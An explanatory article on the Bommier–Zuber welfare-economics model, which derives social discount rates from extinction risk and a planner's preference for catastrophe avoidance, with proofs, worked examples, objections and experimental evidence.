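# Catastrophe avoidance and the discounting of future generations: the Bommier–Zuber model

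## Why would a planner who treats all generations equally discount the future?

The Bommier–Zuber model is a theory in welfare economics about how much weight a society should give to the consumption of people who do not yet exist. In *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, a 2008 paper in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare*, the economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber show that a planner who gives every generation equal standing may still discount the future. The discounting results from a risk of extinction, which can be very small, combined with a wish to avoid outcomes in which only a few generations ever live.

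The planner is an imagined decision-maker who ranks policies on behalf of all generations. Economists use such a planner because many public decisions, such as how much carbon to emit or how fast to use up a mineral, take something from one generation and give it to another.

### The standard welfare function

In most of this literature the planner tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

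SW = U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + γ³U₃ + …

This can be written as the sum of γᵗUₜ over all periods t, where Uₜ is the total utility, or welfare, of the generation living in period t. The factor γ (gamma) is slightly below one, and 1 − γ is the discount rate. If γ is 0.97, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and each year's welfare gets 3 per cent less weight than the previous year's.

Bommier and Zuber put the usual discount rates at between 1 and 5 per cent a year. These rates compound, so at 1 per cent a unit of welfare a century from now has 37 per cent of the weight of a unit today. At 3 per cent it has just under 5 per cent, and at 5 per cent about 0.6 per cent. At the 5 per cent rate, a policy would have to create roughly 170 units of welfare a hundred years from now to make up for one unit lost today.

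Some of what economists call discounting has nothing to do with dates as such. People in the future will probably be richer, and an extra loaf or an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate, sets out the formula that separates this reason from the controversial one. It is the Ramsey equation, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

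r = θ + ηg

Here r is the rate at which the planner discounts extra consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The term θ (theta) is pure time preference, which gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. In his 2008 work on climate policy, William Nordhaus uses a θ of 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent and an η of 2, which gives a rate of 5 per cent, with four of the five points coming from growth.

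The growth term is compatible with equal treatment, because a planner would apply the same reasoning to a rich and a poor person alive today. If future people turned out to be poorer than present ones, the term would change sign and give their extra consumption more weight. Bommier and Zuber set the term aside by calculating their rate for a world in which consumption never changes, so that g is zero. Their social discount rate, written ρ (rho), is the proportion by which the planner's weight on extra consumption falls from one period to the next in such a world. Pure time preference would make ρ positive, and the question is whether anything more defensible could do so.

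### The objection to pure time preference

The classic statement against pure time preference comes from the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), he asks how much we should consider posterity when its interests conflict with our own, and answers that when a man lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view".

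Greaves collects several arguments that later writers have added to the bare appeal to impartiality. In one, a woman named Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and it would make no difference to anyone else. The later life seems clearly the better outcome, since it is better for Sarah and worse for no one, but a planner with a positive θ may have to rank it lower. Another argument is that a planner who applies θ to the past as well as the future would have to treat deaths long ago as worse than deaths today, which few people believe.

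Some arguments favour pure time preference. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on some plausible-looking assumptions, a planner without it would ask the present generation to save more than two thirds of its income for people who will be richer anyway. He considered this excessive. Others reply that the result depends on the utility function, and that a higher η lowers the savings rate without pure time preference. Another argument is that an undiscounted sum over endless generations may be infinite or undefined, so the planner cannot compare policies. But even if this justifies some pure time preference, a tiny rate would solve the problem, so the argument does not support a rate of 1 per cent, let alone 5.

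Bommier and Zuber write that they know of only one argument that gives the discounted sum an ethical basis. This sounds too strong given Arrow's defence, but that defence limits what impartiality can demand of us, while the argument they have in mind does not.

### Extinction as a reason to discount

Sidgwick had already allowed for this in the same sentence, which goes on to say that posterity's interests count as much as those of our contemporaries, except to the extent that our effect on later people, and even their existence, is more uncertain. In the 1970s, the resource economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal expressed a version of this exception mathematically.

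Suppose that in each period there is a probability p that the world ends, if it has lasted until then. The world then survives t periods with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. A generation that never exists adds nothing to total welfare, so a utilitarian planner, who adds up everyone's utility, multiplies the utility of generation t, Uₜ, by the probability that the generation exists. The expected total is the sum over t of (1 − p)ᵗUₜ.

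This is the standard formula with γ equal to 1 − p, so the discount rate is the extinction risk. The planner discounts the future only because people might be extinct by then. A life in the year 3000, if somebody lives it, counts for exactly as much as a life today.

But as Bommier and Zuber point out, anyone who defends a discount rate of 5 per cent in this way must believe that the world will more likely than not end within 14 years. At 1 per cent, the probability that the world will have ended reaches 50 per cent after about 69 years. The table extends their calculation to two other rates.

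| Chance each year that the world ends | Chance that it lasts another century | Years until its end is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 14 |
| 3 per cent | 5 per cent | 23 |
| 1 per cent | 37 per cent | 69 |
| 0.1 per cent | 90 per cent | 693 |

The bottom row shows the figure from the Stern Review, the report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern rejected pure time preference in the strict sense but kept a rate of 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the possibility of extinction. This rate implies nearly a one in ten chance that humanity will be extinct within a century. Adding the growth term brings Stern's discount rate to 1.4 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for Nordhaus. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much to spend on climate policy almost entirely to this difference.

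So extinction risk alone supports a discount rate like Stern's, not the higher rates that Bommier and Zuber describe as usual. One response is to conclude that the usual rates are too high. The derivation is sound, and the low rate it gives is a problem only for those who want both equal treatment and a rate of several per cent. Bommier and Zuber try to show that a planner can have both without believing that extinction is near. They keep the extinction risk but change the planner's attitude to it.

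### Attitudes to risk and to catastrophe

Economists usually describe choice under risk with expected utility theory. The decision-maker gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. They then pick the option with the highest total.

A person can take $100 for certain or accept an even chance of $50 or $150. Both options pay $100 on average, so they are equally good if each further dollar adds the same utility. Suppose instead that utility is the square root of the sum received, so that each further dollar adds less than the one before. The certain $100 then has a utility of 10, while the gamble has an average utility of about 9.66, the average of 7.07 and 12.25. A certain $93.30 would give the same utility as the gamble, so this person is risk averse and would give up as much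 as $6.70 on average to avoid the gamble. If each further dollar added more utility than the one before, the person would prefer to gamble.

The same reasoning applies when the outcomes are numbers of deaths. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney did the early work on this. His *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) defined two attitudes that a planner might take to dangers facing the public.

One reason is catastrophe avoidance, which is risk aversion about the number of lives lost. A planner with this preference chooses a more likely small loss of lives over a less likely large one when the expected loss is the same. For example, a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 100 both have an expected death toll of one. A planner who looks only at expected deaths is indifferent between them, but a planner who wants to avoid catastrophes chooses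 the first, even though the accident is ten times as likely.

Catastrophe avoidance depends on how far people's fates are tied together. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, give the example of the President and Vice President of the United States, who do not travel on the same plane. Suppose, for illustration, that each flight has a 1 per cent chance of crashing. Flying separately reduces the chance that both die from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but creates a 1.98 per cent chance that exactly one dies. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths stay the same. Separate planes only break the link between the two deaths, and a planner who favours catastrophe avoidance will give up something to do that.

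Keeney's other attitude is risk equity, a preference for equalising the independent risks that individuals face. Keeney proved that it conflicts with catastrophe avoidance. For example, if one person faces a 20 per cent risk of death and another faces none, there is a 20 per cent chance of one death and no chance of two. If each instead faces an independent risk of 10 per cent, expected deaths are still 0.2, but the chance that both die rises to 1 per cent and the chance that neither dies rises from 80 to 81 per cent. Equalising the risks has spread out the possible death tolls. Only a planner willing to gamble with the number of deaths would welcome that change, so a planner with a preference for catastrophe avoidance will refuse it.

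The conflict is starker in a larger group. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, compare the certain death of one person, not yet identified, in a population of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for everybody. In a population of 100, the independent risks leave a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 26 per cent chance that two or more people do. Risk equity favours the independent risks, while catastrophe avoidance favours the certain death. The latter choice is not obviously attractive, and whether planners should prefer to avoid catastrophes in this sense is disputed.

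Bommier and Zuber extend the definition from deaths to generations that never come to exist. Suppose the world would otherwise hold 1,000 generations, all equally well off and with lives worth living. A planner with a preference for catastrophe avoidance would rather run a 1 in 10 chance of losing the last 10 generations than a 1 in 100 chance of losing the last 100. The economist Peter Fishburn had already remarked, in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984), that spreading social risks, as this planner would, would be especially appealing if the fate of the human race were at stake. His paper dealt mainly with ways of distributing a given total risk in a society of two people.

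Extinction is the extreme case of a shared risk. Bommier and Zuber contrast a society in which each person flips a coin with one in which the planner flips a single coin for everyone. Each person's chances are the same in both, but in the second everyone has good luck or everyone has bad luck. Extinction works like the single coin. If it comes in period 50, generation 51 and all later generations will not exist.

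The Dasgupta–Heal sum includes the probability that each generation exists, but not how the existence of different generations is correlated. This correlation doesn't matter to a utilitarian planner, but it does matter to one who wants to avoid catastrophe. The second planner may therefore reach a different conclusion about how much people now should give up for descendants, since a single event could prevent all of them from existing.

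## What does the model assume, and how does it turn extinction risk into a discount rate?

Bommier and Zuber assume that time runs in separate periods and that one generation lives in each, so generations never overlap. A single representative person stands for each generation. The outcome xₜ is that person's standard of living in period t, or non-existence if the world has already ended.

The people in the model are identical and care only about themselves. Each maximises the expected value of a utility function u. Non-existence has a utility of 0, so u(x) measures how much better a life at standard of living x is than no life.

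In the model, the world lasts for a finite but unknown number of periods and then ends for good. The planner ranks lotteries over possible histories by their expected utility, using a function U that gives a value to each whole history. The task is to work out what form U can take.

Because the model assumes a finite end, it avoids an old obstacle to treating generations impartially. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) studied preferences over consumption that goes on forever and showed that a few simple postulates, including continuity and stationarity, imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes. Continuity means roughly that small changes in a programme don't abruptly change its ranking, and stationarity means that the ranking of possible futures doesn't depend on the date. An impatient planner prefers good things to come earlier,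 which an impartial planner is not supposed to do.

Bommier and Zuber avoid this result by considering only histories that end. A history can be any length, but it has a finite number of generations, so the planner can weight them all equally without the total becoming infinite. They also cite Fisher's comment on another of Koopmans's papers, which said that economists had adopted the infinite horizon mainly for convenience, to avoid choosing an arbitrary last date.

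### Three axioms

Bommier and Zuber place three conditions on the planner's preferences. The first is Restricted Pareto. The ordinary Pareto principle requires the planner to prefer one option to another if everyone likes it at least as much and someone likes it more. John Harsanyi used this principle in 1955 to derive a utilitarian welfare function. Bommier and Zuber apply it only when the generations' risks are independent. If a single coin toss decides everyone's fate, the planner may depart from individuals' preferences, because people who care only about their own prospects have no reason to mind whether others face the same outcome.

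Under the second axiom, Independence of the Utilities of the Dead, a planner choosing between two risky futures ignores how well off past generations were, since nobody can change that now. The axiom comes from *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, where Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) used it to characterise a family of utilitarian rules. As a by-product, their analysis ruled out social discounting. In the Bommier–Zuber model, too, the axioms alone produce no discounting, which appears only when the planner has to allow for extinction.

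The third axiom, Anonymity, is that the planner is indifferent between two histories that contain the same standards of living in a different order. This excludes pure time preference, because a planner who had it would prefer the history in which the rich generations came first. The axiom applies only to histories that are certain, which is enough for the proof.

### The welfare function

Bommier and Zuber's Proposition 1 is that the planner satisfies all three axioms if and only if U has the form

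U = (1/ε) × [1 − Π(1 − εu(xₜ))]

or is the plain sum of the utilities u(xₜ). The symbol Π means that the terms for all the generations are multiplied together, and εu(xₜ) must always be less than 1. The plain sum is the limit as ε approaches zero, so it counts as the case ε = 0. With two generations, the formula comes to u₁ + u₂ − εu₁u₂, which is the utilitarian total minus a term that depends on both generations at once.

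The proof adds one generation at a time. If only the first generation exists, only one person faces risk. Under restricted Pareto, the planner must then rank lotteries as that person would, so U can be set equal to u(x₁).

Now suppose that others follow. By Independence of the Utilities of the Dead, the planner's ranking of what happens from period 2 onwards cannot depend on x₁. Two expected-utility functions that rank every lottery in the same way can differ only in their scale and zero point, which gives

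U(x₁, x₂, …) = u(x₁) + w(x₁) × U₂(x₂, x₃, …)

where U₂ is the planner's utility for the later history and w(x₁) is a positive number. The first generation's standard of living can change the scale of later welfare, but not the order in which the planner ranks possible futures.

Anonymity determines w. With two generations at standards of living x and y, swapping them must leave the total unchanged:

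u(x) + w(x)u(y) = u(y) + w(y)u(x)

Rearranging this shows that [1 − w(x)]/u(x) equals [1 − w(y)]/u(y). As x and y can be any two standards of living, the ratio must be a constant. Calling it ε gives w(x) = 1 − εu(x). Swapping the first and third generations in a history of three then shows that ε is the same in every period. Repeated substitution gives

U = u(x₁) + [1 − εu(x₁)]u(x₂) + [1 − εu(x₁)][1 − εu(x₂)]u(x₃) + …

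This form is the product formula rewritten. Because the order of the terms in a product makes no difference, later generations do not count for less, although they seem to in this form when ε is positive.

Bommier and Zuber add that the full Pareto principle would leave only the plain sum. Suppose, for example, that a coin toss gives each of two generations a utility of either 3 or 1, and that ε is 0.1. If each generation has its own coin, the planner's expected utility is 3.6. If they share one coin, it is 3.5, because the product u₁u₂ is larger on average when the two utilities rise and fall together. Each generation's own prospects are the same in both cases, so the full Pareto principle would require the planner to be indifferent, which is possible only if ε is zero.

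### Measuring catastrophe avoidance

Suppose that everyone who ever lives has the same utility u. A world that lasts N periods then has total welfare of [1 − (1 − εu)ᴺ]/ε, and one further generation adds u(1 − εu)ᴺ. If u is 1 and ε is 0.1, the first generation adds 1, the second adds 0.9 and the third adds 0.81. When ε is positive, each generation adds less than the one before, just as each further dollar adds less utility for a risk-averse person.

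Bommier and Zuber's index of catastrophe avoidance, εu, is the proportion by which this addition falls each time. It is a version of the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, economists' usual measure of risk aversion, applied to the number of generations. The index is 10 per cent in the example and zero for a utilitarian planner.

A positive ε also meets Keeney's definition of catastrophe avoidance in *Equity and Public Risk*. In the earlier example of a 1,000-generation world, if the index is 1 per cent, losing the last 100 generations reduces total welfare about 16 times as much as losing the last 10. Since the larger loss is only ten times less likely, the planner prefers to risk the smaller one.

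Rheinberger and Treich get the same result with two people whose survival depends on a coin toss. Being alive has a utility of 1. If the coin decides whether both live or both die, the formula gives an expected welfare of 1 − 0.5ε. If it decides which one of them lives, the formula gives 1. A planner with a positive ε therefore prefers that exactly one person survives, while a planner with a negative ε prefers that both live or die together.

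### Adding the risk of extinction

Suppose the world faces a constant extinction risk p that the planner cannot change. The chance that the world lasts exactly T periods is p(1 − p)ᵀ. The planner multiplies the value of each possible history by its probability and adds up the results.

We can find the discount rate by holding consumption constant and starting with a world that is certain to last T periods. Under the product formula, a small increase in any generation's utility raises total welfare by (1 − εu)ᵀ⁻¹ times that increase. This factor depends on T but not on which generation gains, so the planner treats all T generations equally.

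When the length of the world is uncertain, generation t benefits only if the world lasts at least t periods. The planner's weight on its extra utility is therefore

weight of generation t = the sum, over all T from t upwards, of p(1 − p)ᵀ(1 − εu)ᵀ⁻¹

This is a geometric series, and moving from one generation to the next multiplies it by (1 − p)(1 − εu). The social discount rate is the proportion by which the weight falls:

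ρ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − εu) = p + (1 − p)εu

In Proposition 2, the discount rate has two parts, the extinction risk p and the index of catastrophe avoidance ε, with ε scaled down slightly by the chance of survival. If ε is zero, the discount rate equals p, as in Dasgupta and Heal's argument.

Bommier and Zuber give a longer derivation of the formula, which separates the direct gain to generation t from the effect of that gain on the weight of everyone after it. The last line of their derivation mistakenly starts a geometric sum at 0 instead of 1. The result still holds, because the error changes a factor that is the same for every generation and cancels when one weight is divided by another.

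If the extinction risk is 0.1 per cent, the figure in the Stern Review, and the index is 1.4 per cent, a value chosen for illustration, the discount rate is 0.1 + 0.999 × 1.4, or about 1.5 per cent. The table shows the results for other levels of risk.

| Extinction risk per period | Expected number of generations | Discount rate, utilitarian planner | Discount rate, index of 1.4 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
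| 1 per cent | about 100 | 1 per cent | 2.39 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | about 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1.50 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | about 10,000 | 0.01 per cent | 1.41 per cent |
| 0.0001 per cent | about 1,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent | 1.40 per cent |

Bommier and Zuber compare these figures with annual discount rates, which requires treating each period as a year and each year's population as a separate generation. If periods lasted 25 years, a planner would need an index of about 30 per cent per period to reach a rate of 1.4 per cent a year.

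### Why the rate does not vanish

Bommier and Zuber explain that an almost negligible risk has such an effect because extinction destroys more when it is less likely. If p, the probability of extinction in any period, falls to a tenth, the expected number of generations, which is about 1/p, rises tenfold. Extinction is then ten times less likely in any period but cuts off an expected future ten times as long.

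The discount rate depends only on the ratio between the weights of different generations. When p is already small, reducing it further makes all early endings rarer in nearly the same proportion, which lowers the weights of generations 1 and 51 together and hardly changes their ratio. Long histories become more likely, but they do little to raise the relative weight of later generations, because extra consumption adds very little to total welfare in a world that has had thousands of generations. The argument holds however small p is, as long as it is above zero, because the model excludes a world that never ends.

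According to Bommier and Zuber, the planner most wants to avoid an outcome in which only a few generations ever live, and they have given up most of what they had for successors who never exist. *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2014), which applies a later version of the model to climate change, gives a similar explanation. Later generations cannot benefit from the sacrifices of earlier ones if the world collapses in between, so a risk-averse planner puts more weight on the earlier ones.

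Suppose that, in the example, generation 1 could give up a little consumption to benefit generation 51. At an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, there is a 5 per cent chance that the world ends before generation 51 and the sacrifice is wasted. A utilitarian planner would accept the sacrifice if generation 51 gained at least 1.05 units for each unit given up. A planner with an index of 1.4 per cent would require 2.13 units. Histories that end before generation 51 have only a 5 per cent probability, but they account for 53 per cent of this planner's weight on generation 1's consumption, because an extra unit of utility adds more to the total in a short history.

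### A rate that rises with prosperity

The index equals ε times u, so the discount rate depends on how well off people are. If each generation's utility doubled, an index of 1.4 per cent would become 2.8 per cent. This effect is separate from the growth term in the Ramsey equation, because the discount rate is higher in a richer world than in a poorer one even if consumption is constant in both.

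The planner's problem can also be written one period at a time. Let Vₜ be expected welfare from period t onwards, given that the world has reached it. Then

Vₜ = u(xₜ) + (1 − p)(1 − εu(xₜ))Vₜ₊₁

Hirofumi Uzawa in 1968 and Larry Epstein in 1983 had already studied preferences of this kind. Economists studying growth had found that an economy behaves much as it does in standard growth models when the discount rate rises with consumption, as it does here if ε is positive.

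Bommier and colleagues use continuous time, which simplifies the formula. If the extinction risk μ and consumption are constant, the discount rate is μ + εu. For a planner who adds up utilities and has a pure time preference of θ, it is μ + θ. The two rates are the same if θ equals εu, so one cannot tell from the discount rate alone whether a planner favours earlier generations or wants to avoid catastrophe.

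### When ε is negative

The axioms also allow a planner who favours risk equity. For this planner ε is negative, each additional generation adds more to total welfare than the one before, and the discount rate is lower than the extinction risk. With p at 0.1 per cent and an index of −0.05 per cent, the discount rate is about 0.05 per cent.

But the rate can fall only so far. When the index ε is negative, the value of a long history grows exponentially with its length. If that value grows faster than the probability of such a history shrinks, expected welfare is infinite and the planner cannot compare policies. With constant consumption, expected welfare is finite only if ρ is above zero, so an index of −0.2 per cent is too low for an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent. Any negative index makes expected welfare infinite once p is small enough, whereas a positive index keeps it finite at every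 p above zero.

### Recovering the ordinary formula

Bommier and Zuber concede that the product form is harder to use than a sum. Their Proposition 3 gives a condition under which the familiar discounted sum returns. Suppose that the utility of anyone who exists is 1 + λv(x), where v(x) depends on consumption and λ is a very small number. Existing is then worth about 1, and the difference between living well and living badly is tiny in comparison. The index of catastrophe avoidance is practically the same for everybody and equals ε. As λ approaches zero, the planner ranks consumption plans by the sum of γᵗv(xₜ), with

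γ = (1 − p)(1 − ε)

This is the standard welfare function with a constant discount rate. If p is 0.1 per cent and ε is 1.4 per cent, γ is about 0.985, which again gives a discount rate of about 1.5 per cent.

The method comes from Bommier's *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* (2006), which studies a person who does not know how long they will live. Traditional models of lifetime saving assume that people are risk neutral about the length of their lives. Bommier dropped this assumption and found that time discounting is directly related to people's attitudes to that risk. The 2008 Bommier–Zuber model applies the same idea to the human race, with generations in place of years of life.

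The simplification depends on a strong claim about the value of existing. Bommier and Zuber accept that this claim is disputable and cite Blackorby and colleagues, who argue that some states of extreme poverty are worse than non-existence from the planner's point of view. A planner who accepts this argument cannot treat differences between lives as negligible and must use the period-by-period formula, in which the discount rate varies with the standard of living.

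## Should a planner prefer to avoid catastrophes in this sense?

In the Bommier–Zuber model, the discount rate exceeds the extinction risk only if ε is positive. Bommier and Zuber don't argue that it should be. They find both catastrophe avoidance and risk equity appealing and don't choose between them.

They do mention two points in favour of catastrophe avoidance. One is Fishburn's remark about spreading social risks when the fate of the human race is at stake. The other is evidence cited in Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* that many people would endorse the principle for very large risks, such as the end of the world. Bommier and colleagues later suggested that, for a given expected date of collapse, a planner should also want to avoid a collapse in the very near future because total welfare across time would then be very low. They call the standard model's neutrality towards this risk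 "a very peculiar choice".

Rheinberger and Treich discuss a related argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One problem creates a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die, and another will certainly kill 200. Expected deaths are 200 in both cases. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing about two thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

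This is plausible, but it does not show that a planner should be risk averse about the number of lives. Losing two thirds of a country would also ruin the lives of many survivors and might prevent later generations from existing. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson argues that such destabilisation is often what makes a loss catastrophic, and that Keeney's definition is plausible only if "fatality" covers losses of this kind. Once a planner counts these losses, Sunstein's first problem has the larger expected loss, and even a risk-neutral planner would deal with it first.

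Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, suggests that catastrophe avoidance may appeal only to people who worry that a disaster for one generation endangers the next. The planner in the Bommier–Zuber model already counts every generation that extinction would prevent, so this worry can't justify a positive ε.

The remaining claim is that a further generation adds less to total welfare when many have already lived. Diminishing value is reasonable for money, but a life is worth as much to the person who lives it whether 10 generations came before or 10,000. The philosopher Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, finds it especially plausible that value rises in proportion to the benefit when several human lives are at stake. Someone who favours a positive ε therefore also seems to need the claim that a reasonably long human history matters apart from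 the value of the lives in it.

### The preference for unequal outcomes

In Rheinberger and Treich's coin toss, each of two people has an even chance of surviving, whether they share one fate or exactly one of them lives. A planner with a positive ε prefers the unequal outcome, valuing it at 1 and the shared fate at 1 − 0.5ε.

The total is also 1 if the planner chooses the survivor in advance, so the function treats that choice and a fair draw as equally good. Utilitarianism has the same defect. The example also shows that Keeney's conflict between catastrophe avoidance and risk equity need not arise when risks are linked, because drawing lots for who survives equalises the two people's risks without changing the number of deaths. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends Keeney's result to such cases and derives conditions under which more equal and more closely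 correlated risks make a situation more catastrophic.

Fleurbaey's objection, as Bommier and Zuber report it, is that catastrophe avoidance implies a preference for inequality after the event. In 1968 Thomas Schelling gave an example where this preference looks wrong. A family of four must fly, and one of four aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they fly separately, one of them will certainly die. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that all of them die, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's risk is one in four either way, but Schelling thought the family should fly together because this almost eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

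The objection is weaker when the alternative is never existing. Generations in the model do not overlap, so none can mourn another. Inequality also normally means that one person is worse off than another, and if the world ends after period 50, there is nobody in generation 51 to be worse off. If never existing counted as a disadvantage, the only perfectly equal history would be one in which nobody ever lived, since every history in the model ends.

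But this reply does not help with inequality between generations that do exist. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two generations are certain to exist. If one has a utility of 3 and the other of 1, the product formula gives a total of 3.7. If both have a utility of 2, it gives 3.6. The planner therefore prefers the unequal history, even without any risk. The planner may still want to share consumption equally if extra consumption adds little enough to the utility of the rich. The problem also disappears in the limiting case that restores the ordinary discounted sum, where differences between lives are tiny compared with the value of existing.

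### Overruling everyone affected

The coin toss also conflicts with the full Pareto principle, which would require the planner to be indifferent. A planner with a positive ε would even overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose again that ε is 0.1, and that the plan to save exactly one person has a 4 per cent chance of saving neither. Each person then has a 48 per cent chance of survival, so both would prefer a shared fate that gives them a 50 per cent chance. But the planner's expected welfare is 0.96 under the plan to save exactly one and 0.95 under the shared fate, so the planner chooses the plan to save exactly one.

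Bommier and Zuber reply that a planner should also coordinate people's behaviour to avoid outcomes that are bad for society. Fleurbaey gives a different reason for relaxing the principle. In his example, Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 2, or a coin toss can give 4 to one and 0 to the other. Both expect 2 either way, so they are indifferent. But one of them is bound to lose from the toss, and would object if they knew the result. A planner who treats the two options as equal is therefore respecting preferences that depend on Ann and Bob not knowing who will lose.

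This is a good argument against the full Pareto principle, but it does not support a positive ε. Fleurbaey uses it to defend planners who prefer the equal split, and a planner with a positive ε prefers the toss. He also keeps the principle for risks where everyone ends up as well off as everyone else in every outcome, since the population is then like one person taking a risk.

The Bommier–Zuber planner can violate even this weaker condition. Suppose two people can either each have a utility of 0.49 for certain or share a coin toss that gives them both 1 or both 0. They both prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for each. With ε at 0.1, the planner values the certain option at about 0.956 and the toss at 0.95, and so imposes the certain option. Extinction is a different kind of risk, because the generations before it have lived and those after it never will. But the same ε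 determines the planner's attitude to both kinds of risk, so anyone who chooses a positive ε because of extinction must also accept results like this.

### A certain loss or an even chance

Bommier and Zuber credit an associate editor of the journal with another hard case. A planner with a preference for catastrophe avoidance would rather lose the last generation for certain than face an even chance that the last two both exist or neither does. The expected number of generations is the same, but the second of the two adds less to the total than the first, so a half chance of both is worth less than the certainty of one.

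For a single generation the preference is slight. With an index of 1.4 per cent, the planner would take the gamble if the last two generations had a 50.4 per cent chance of existing instead of 50. The preference is much stronger when more generations are at stake. The same planner would rather lose the last 100 generations for certain than gamble on the last 200, unless the chance that all 200 exist is at least 80 per cent. A utilitarian would gamble at any chance above 50 per cent.

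### Do unaffected people change the ranking?

Rheinberger and Treich note that many scholars object to welfare functions of this type because the welfare of people whom a policy does not affect can still influence the choice. The charge is only partly true of the Bommier–Zuber function. Let A be the product of the terms 1 − εu for everyone the policy affects, and B the same product for everyone else. Total welfare is then

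U = (1/ε) × (1 − A × B)

If the unaffected people's outcomes are certain, B is a fixed positive number that scales A equally under every policy, so it cannot change the ranking. If their outcomes are uncertain but independent of the affected people's, the average of A × B is the average of A times the average of B, so B again makes no difference.

This changes when the generations' risks are correlated. Suppose that a coin gives an unaffected generation a utility of 3 on heads and 1 on tails. One policy gives another generation the same utilities, and a second policy reverses them, giving it 1 on heads and 3 on tails. Neither generation has reason to prefer one policy to the other. But with ε at 0.1, the planner's expected welfare is 3.5 under the first policy and 3.7 under the second. The planner's preference for the second policy reflects the same concern with shared fates that motivates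 the model, so it is hardly a separate objection.

Some rival theories do worse. Fleurbaey favours a family of welfare functions that can express an aversion to inequality, but under these functions the welfare of people long dead can affect how the planner ranks risks to the living. He regards this as a serious difficulty, but leaving the dead out would make the ranking depend on the date of the evaluation, which he calls "a deep rationality failure".

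Fleurbaey also proves that a planner can avoid all such problems only by giving up both catastrophe avoidance and aversion to unequal utilities. Suppose the planner must follow a group's unanimous preference whenever the group shares a risk equally and everyone else faces none, and must never reject an option that the planner considers better in every possible state of the world. The planner then has to rank options essentially by a weighted sum of expected utilities, which rules out both preferences.

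### What people choose in experiments

Rheinberger and Treich's table lists 19 results from studies of life-and-death choices. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, the opposite of catastrophe avoidance. Three show avoidance, and three are mixed.

Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people in 1995 about safety on the London Underground. 20 per cent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23 per cent favoured preventing large accidents.

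In a study by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, 53 people chose how to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 per cent risk of death. Giving the whole supply to the 50 northerners would reduce their risk to 5 per cent and leave the 50 southerners at 15 per cent. Expected deaths are 10 either way. All but one participant chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses spread the possible death tolls more widely. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96. The participants were probably choosing the fairer option, since their choices almost perfectly matched their answers when Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer.

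A cleaner test keeps everyone's risk the same. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton and colleagues asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person and independent risks for everybody. Of the 118 participants, 100 preferred the certain death when the group had 100 people. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 participants preferred the independent risks.

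People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain over a one in three chance of saving everyone, but when the same options were worded in terms of deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

This evidence bears only weakly on extinction. The choices are hypothetical, and most involve fewer than 1,000 people, whose deaths would not threaten any later generation. Participants may also become numb to additional deaths as the numbers rise, which would make them accept catastrophes without a considered preference for them.

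Yeo's more recent experiment asked what people are morally required to do, whereas many earlier studies asked what they preferred. In one scenario, a ship's captain can either take a 90 per cent chance of saving all 50 people on an island or save exactly 45, chosen by lot. For other participants, the choice was between a 10 per cent chance of saving all 50 and saving exactly 5. The view that one must take the certain option, which corresponds to catastrophe avoidance, was the least popular both in this scenario and in a second one involving toxic gas. But Yeo had only 201 usable responses, because about half of the participants failed an attention check, and the results were statistically compatible with an even split between the three possible views. They show that people disagree, but give little reason to think that most would want a planner with a positive ε.

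### Lives worse than non-existence

Bommier and Zuber derive their discount rate for histories in which every generation has a utility above zero, so that every life is better than non-existence. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert doubt that a planner should always count such lives as better than non-existence. Their rules use a critical level of utility, and a life below that level reduces total welfare even if it is worth living for the person who lives it. The Bommier–Zuber planner cannot count a life worth living as a loss, because Restricted Pareto requires the planner to rank existence against non-existence as the individual would. This requirement assumes that people can compare their own lives with never having lived.

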